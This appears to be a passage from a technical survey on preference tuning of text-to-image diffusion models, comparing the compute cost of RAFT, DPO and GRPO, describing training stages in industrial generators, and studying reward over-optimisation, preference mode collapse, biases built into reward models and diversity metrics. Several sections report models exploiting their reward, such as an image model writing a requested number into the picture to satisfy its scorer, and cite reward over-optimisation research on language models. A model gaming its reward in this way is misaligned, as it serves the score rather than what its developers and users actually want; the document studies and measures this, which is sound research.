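The table measures compute for all these methods in forward passes through the generator, assuming that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. Sampling takes 50 steps without guidance, except that Diffusion-DRO uses a 20-step sampler and is assumed to stop at the noise level it needs, about halfway through on average. The figures are for one prompt, with each sample used once in training.

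| Method | Sampling | Training | Copies of the generator | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only, fixed data | 0 | 3 | 1 | One good example |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 0 | 8 | 2 | One judged pair |
| Diffusion-DRO | about 10 | 9 | 3 | One good example |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 400 | 3 | 1 | A scorer |
| Online DPO, best and worst of 8 | 400 | 8 | 2 | A scorer |
| GRPO, group of 8, all steps | 400 | 1,600 | 2 | A scorer |

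On fixed data, DPO, which also trains on the loser, needs 2.7 times as much computation per pair as training on the winner alone. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained every method for one pass through the data, so DPO also received more computation, which could explain part of its lead. A winners-only run with 2.7 times as many updates would settle the question, as would tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

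If a developer already generates eight samples, ignoring the worst one saves little computation. RAFT needs 403 units and online DPO needs 408. If training uses every sample eight times, as in CRPO, the totals per use are 53 and 58. The better arguments for RAFT are that its loss can't push the model away from anything and that it needs no reference model.

Keeping that reference as a second copy of the model, at two bytes per parameter, takes 2 GB for the video model above and 160 GB for an 80-billion-parameter generator. With LoRA, the second copy is unnecessary, because switching off the learned corrections restores the reference model. Diffusion-DRO's recent copy would then be a second small set of corrections.

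These figures leave out the work of making the fixed data. Generating two 50-step samples adds 100 units per pair, though other people may have already done this. Human labelling can't be converted into these units, and each of the 182,000 video pairs needed three annotators. The table also doesn't show how much quality improves per unit. Measuring that would require an experiment in which RAFT and online DPO use the same samples, scorer and total computation, and none of the comparisons here does this.

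### The order of stages in large generators

Several developers of large generators use both methods in sequence. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes curated fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. For the first stage, annotators helped select clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic images to make the model's output more realistic. Like RAFT, this stage trains only on preferred images, but the report doesn't describe them as the model's own samples, so it isn't RAFT.

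For the DPO stage, the model generated several images per prompt from different random seeds. Annotators picked the best and the worst, or marked them all unsatisfactory. Some prompts came with a reference image, which could serve as the winner. If the generated images differed greatly from it, annotators chose the worst of them as the loser. The loss is a flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO with a constant $\beta$, the form that worked better in the video experiment.

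The Qwen-Image developers chose this order mostly to limit computation. They used DPO for training at a relatively large scale because it works offline and needs little computation, and kept GRPO for a small final refinement. The last row of the cost table shows why, although practical versions of GRPO often train on only some of the denoising steps.

The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), on an 80-billion-parameter model from Tencent, gives each stage a different job:

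| Stage | Method | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on curated, human-annotated examples | Quality across many kinds of image, later stages using better examples |
| 2 | DPO | Fewer distortions and visual artefacts |
| 3 | MixGRPO, a cheaper form of GRPO | Match to the prompt, realism and aesthetics |
| 4 | SRPO, which uses the gradient of a reward model | Realistic light, colour and skin |
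| 5 | ReDA, an in-house method | Closeness to a set of high-reward images |

The DPO stage first uses a large set of pairs, which makes sampling more stable, and then a smaller set of high-quality samples, which improves realism. Using DPO against distortions makes sense because it is easier to show a malformed hand in the losing image of a pair than to describe it in a reward function. Professional evaluators gave the finished model a relative win rate of 14.1% over its predecessor on 1,000 prompts. That comparison covers the whole model, including its new architecture and data, so it can't show what any one stage contributed.

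The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three-part training order as Qwen-Image. Its DPO stage uses a mix of human and machine-generated preferences, and the report credits this stage with better layout and text rendering and fewer artefacts. DPO-tuned models can also be used in distillation, which trains a model to sample in fewer steps. The survey by Liu and colleagues notes that SD3-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion 3, used them this way.

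Wu, Ruan and colleagues found that DPO helps after fine-tuning, which supports the first half of this order, as does the simple example above. But these reports include no tests of other orders, and the developers may have chosen theirs for cost or convenience.

Some newer projects use online rewards without first training on fixed preference pairs. *Lens* (2026) describes its post-training strategy as reinforcement learning and applies DiffusionNFT to 8,406 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, as the reward function. DiffusionNFT still uses rejected samples, because it trains the model away from those that score below average.

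*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) tunes two large open generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, in two stages. The first stage combines rewards for human preference, faithfulness to the prompt and specific constraints. In the second, the developers examine how the best model from the first stage exploits those rewards, write new rewards to counter those exploits, and train a second model with the new rewards.

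## Reward scores against diversity

Developers have to notice that a model is exploiting the reward before they can counter it, and the reward score doesn't show it. They need a better judge than the reward model used in training to detect over-optimisation, and a measure that compares many outputs with one another to detect a loss of variety.

### How true quality rises and falls

The most careful measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence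 from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

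RAFT repeats best-of-$n$ selection, so the first curve gives a rough idea of what several rounds might do. The table uses invented constants ($a = 1$, $b = 0.3$) and assumes the model learns each round's target perfectly.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Proxy score | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 2.29 | 0.72 |

The proxy score rises in every round, but the true score falls in the third.

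If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in gold score must have another cause, such as systematic errors in the proxy. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimised.

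DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but language models trained with it show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

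The training statistics were of little use as warnings. Neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking the pairs was closely related to its win rate, and the probability of the preferred answers fell while win rates were still improving. Fu and colleagues treat a rise in the winner's denoising loss as a sign of damage, but the language results suggest that a small rise may be harmless at first.

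### Signs of over-optimisation in diffusion models

None of these curves comes from a diffusion model. The reinforcement-learning curve is hard to reproduce for one because it requires the likelihoods of images. The best-of-$n$ curve doesn't require them, so researchers could repeat that half of Gao and colleagues' experiment on an image generator.

Researchers usually tune a model on one reward and check it with another. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) plots the second score against the first and treats a decline or a slow rise as over-optimisation. By this test, DDPO did worse than the paper's own method after tuning for aesthetic score. *VARD* (2025) adds FID as a check on drift and reports that, without a KL penalty, images lost fidelity as the reward rose.

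The most obvious exploits are visible without a second scorer. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, a model rewarded for images that compress poorly ended up producing noise. Another, asked for a certain number of animals, wrote the number in the picture, and the vision-language model that supplied the reward accepted it. A second scorer can miss subtler faults if it has the same weaknesses as the first. PickScore and two versions of HPSv2 may share weaknesses, for example, because all three are fine-tuned from CLIP, as *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) notes.

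### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term preference mode collapse for a model that converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images. This loss of variety is not visible in reward scores. To study it, Chen, Hu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, two versions of GRPO for image generators, using HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the reward.

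Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Identity:** The prompts ask for portraits with a stated age, ethnicity, gender and facial feature. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of faces, so lower is better.
- **Style:** The prompts name one of 27 art styles. For each generated image, the method finds the closest painting in WikiArt, a collection of real art. It then estimates how much of the collection the model would reach with unlimited samples, relative to what real paintings reach.
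- **Layout:** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws a box around each object, and the score is one minus the average overlap between images for the same prompt.
- **Photographic properties:** The prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, brightness or contrast. The score adds up the standard deviations of these three properties across the images.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Photographic |
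|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |

Both methods raised the reward but reduced variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO achieved the higher reward and lost more variety, with its style coverage falling by three quarters.

Checking other preference scorers would have given little warning. PickScore stayed between 0.239 and 0.241, and ImageReward moved only from 1.670 to 1.664 with DanceGRPO and 1.703 with Flow-GRPO. GenEval, the benchmark for objects, counts and positions, gave a clearer sign, falling from 0.663 to 0.522 with DanceGRPO and 0.517 with Flow-GRPO.

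DivGenBench mostly tests whether a model can follow varied instructions. Only the layout measure compares images for the same prompt, so a model could draw the same painting every time it gets a particular Baroque prompt and still cover the style. Miscounting can also raise the layout score. If two images show the same three boats in the same places, their overlap is 1. If the second image wrongly adds two boats, the overlap falls to 3/5 and the layout counts as more varied.

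### Correcting the reward

Chen and colleagues blame a bias in the reward model, HPSv2.1, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt asks for something else. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, so they looked for a more general adjustment of the same kind.

HPSv2.1 scores an image by the similarity between its embedding and the embedding $e$ of the prompt. Their method, D²-Align, learns a vector $v$ that shifts the prompt embedding in two opposite directions:

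$$e_+ = \frac{e + v}{\|e + v\|}, \qquad e_- = \frac{e - v}{\|e - v\|}, \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

With $\omega = 1.5$, the adjusted embedding $\tilde e$ lies beyond $e_+$, on the side away from $e_-$. The first stage freezes the generator and trains $v$ for 3,000 steps to maximise the adjusted score of the generator's own images. The second stage freezes $v$ and tunes the generator on the adjusted score for 20 steps. Since $v$ is trained to favour the untuned model's images, the correction may work partly by reducing the reward for moving away from the reference model.

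| Model | HPSv2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Photographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the adjusted score | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D²-Align trained the generator for far fewer steps than the two GRPO methods, so the fairer test is the second row, which keeps DanceGRPO's original settings and changes only the reward. This adjusted version gained much less on HPSv2.1, and stopping ordinary DanceGRPO early might also have preserved variety. But early stopping probably would not have made the model more varied than untuned FLUX, whereas the adjusted version is at least slightly better than FLUX on all four measures.

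The user studies support the main finding without relying on a reward model. In the first, 20 people chose the best of five images for each of 100 prompts. D²-Align received 48.2% of the overall votes, compared with 20% by chance. In the second, they judged which model best delivered the requested variety. For photographic properties, D²-Align received 33.7% of the votes and untuned FLUX 26.7%, but DanceGRPO received only 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, so people could see the collapse too.

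### What carries over to RAFT and DPO

Like DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, RAFT learns from scored samples of its current model. With HPSv2.1 as the scorer, both RAFT and online DPO should therefore also drift towards glossy pictures. The speed of the collapse under GRPO can't be used to predict the speed under RAFT, because there is no known number of RAFT rounds equivalent to 300 GRPO steps.

Offline DPO on human-labelled pairs does not use a scorer, but it can still learn the tastes in its data, just as HPSv2 and PickScore learned theirs from the same kind of human choices.

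The correction could also work in other methods that use a scorer. The adjusted score is a single number per image, so RAFT could rank images by it and online DPO could use it to build preference pairs. Neither would need a gradient from the reward model. The D²-Align paper tests only methods based on policy gradients or reward gradients.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes another remedy, a KL penalty that is stronger in the early denoising steps, when the layout forms, and weaker later. For flow-matching models, the weights derived from the Diffusion-DPO loss do the reverse and almost remove the penalty in the early, high-noise steps. This is another reason to prefer a constant $\beta$.

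### Diversity after DPO and after ranking

*Adjoint Matching* (2024) measured diversity under DPO directly. It tuned a flow-matching image model with several methods, each for about the same time, and computed the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. DreamSim is a network that estimates how similar two images look. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) used DreamSim to measure the diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images before and after DDPO, with PickScore as the reward. The table also includes Fan and colleagues' earlier test of reward weighting and RAFT on Stable Diffusion 3, which measured diversity by the distances between CLIP embeddings. DRaFT-1 tunes the generator with the gradient of the reward model.

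| Tuning | Generator | Share of diversity kept | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Flow-matching model | 96% | Slightly lower |
| DRaFT-1 | Flow-matching model | 48% | Higher |
| Reward-weighted | Stable Diffusion 3 | 73% | Higher |
| RAFT | Stable Diffusion 3 | 43% | Slightly higher |
| DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53% | Higher |

DPO appeared to preserve diversity best in this test, but the model's CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2 score all fell slightly. DPO may therefore have preserved diversity only because it hardly changed the model. A useful comparison would train a model with each method to the same reward score and then measure diversity.

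The percentages are also hard to compare across measures. For the same DDPO-tuned model, DreamSim distance fell to 53% of its original value, but recall, which measures how much of a reference set the model's outputs cover, fell to 22%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that Diffusion-DPO gradually reduces both quality and diversity. Their explanation is that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and Diffusion-DPO treats prediction errors that leave this surface the same as errors that stay on it. In their toy experiment, a small model generates points on a circle in 32 dimensions, and the preference pairs favour the right half. DPO moves the points to the right, but many end up off the circle.

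Their remedy, anisotropic preference optimisation (APO), replaces the squared length of each prediction error $\delta$ in the Diffusion-DPO loss with

$$R(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J^\top \delta\|^2$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the reference model's prediction changes when the noisy image changes slightly. The prediction changes fastest when the image moves in directions that leave the surface, so errors in those directions count for more. One extra forward pass through the reference model per image is enough to estimate the second term.

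Wang and colleagues say that APO preserves diversity throughout training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its images beat Diffusion-DPO's in an average of 63% to 64% of comparisons across four automatic scores, depending on the prompt set. Those scores rate the quality of one image at a time, so the win rates don't measure diversity.

The small test on Stable Diffusion 3 remains the main measurement for reward weighting and RAFT. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) offers some indirect evidence on over-optimisation. Reward-weighted tuning came second in its ranking of methods by human preference, while DRaFT and ReFL, which both use reward gradients, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise.

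### Tastes built into reward models

Different reward models give higher scores to different visual styles. In tests on image inpainting, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that PickScore, unlike HPSv2, gives higher scores to images with dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Switching from one scorer to the other may therefore change the style of a model's images without making them more varied.

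*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another preference model, give higher scores to images with more attractive faces. Many of these scorers are fine-tuned from CLIP, which doesn't show this pattern, so the bias seems to come from the human preference data. ImageReward is less affected, perhaps because its annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. This bias could contribute to the near-identical portraits that Chen and colleagues saw after tuning.

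*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally give their highest scores to images of White people. The researchers also optimised images with ReNO, which searches for starting noise that leads to a high score and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Optimising for HPS and ImageReward made varied subjects converge towards White ones, while optimising for PickScore caused the largest increases in skin exposure and in images classified as unsafe for work. RAFT's best-of-$K$ step is a cruder search of the same kind, so these biases could enter its training data before fine-tuning begins.

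A scorer's weak preference can build up over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose a model draws two groups of people equally often, and the scorer rates one group 0.2 standard deviations higher. Best-of-8 selection then picks the favoured group 57% of the time. If the model learns perfectly from the selected images in each round, that group's share rises to 62% after two rounds and 65% after three. Counting the groups across a few hundred images would reveal the shift.

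Combining reward models can help when they favour different images. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that averaging the choices of several reward models made tuning more resistant to reward hacking. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding CLIP to the HPSv2.1 reward raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, which was still below that of untuned FLUX. The same change lowered DanceGRPO's coverage from 0.130 to 0.108.

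### What each metric misses

CLIP and CLAP similarity, preference scores and human ratings of single images each apply to one output at a time, so they don't measure a loss of variety. Raters have to see several outputs side by side to judge variety.

Fréchet distances such as FID and FAD compare whole sets, but only through their means and covariances. Suppose each real image reduces to a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the generated numbers follow a standard normal distribution. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the distance is zero even though most generated values are unlike any real one. A Fréchet distance also pools all prompts, so a model that produces one fixed image per prompt can score well if the prompts are varied enough. A deliberate change of style raises the distance just as collapse does, which is one reason Tango 2's worse FAD was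 hard to interpret.

Recall and coverage have a similar problem because they also need a reference set. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) therefore prefers measures that compare the generated images only with one another. The simplest is the average distance between pairs, using networks such as DreamSim or LPIPS. The Vendi score instead estimates the effective number of different images. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) computes it from a table of similarities between all the images, as the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, scaled to add up to one:

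$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The average distance between pairs of images and the Vendi score can disagree. If 100 images form two groups of 50 identical pictures, with a distance of 1 between the groups, the average distance is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 for 100 images that all differ from one another by 0.5. If similarity is one minus distance, the Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 19 for the second, so it shows a collapse that the average distance does not.

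Neither measure distinguishes variety from defects, because distorted hands and random texture also make images differ from one another. Similarly, the points that left the circle in the toy experiment may lie far apart. A diversity score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of quality. The score also depends on the guidance weight, so a fair comparison between tuned models has to use the same weight for each.
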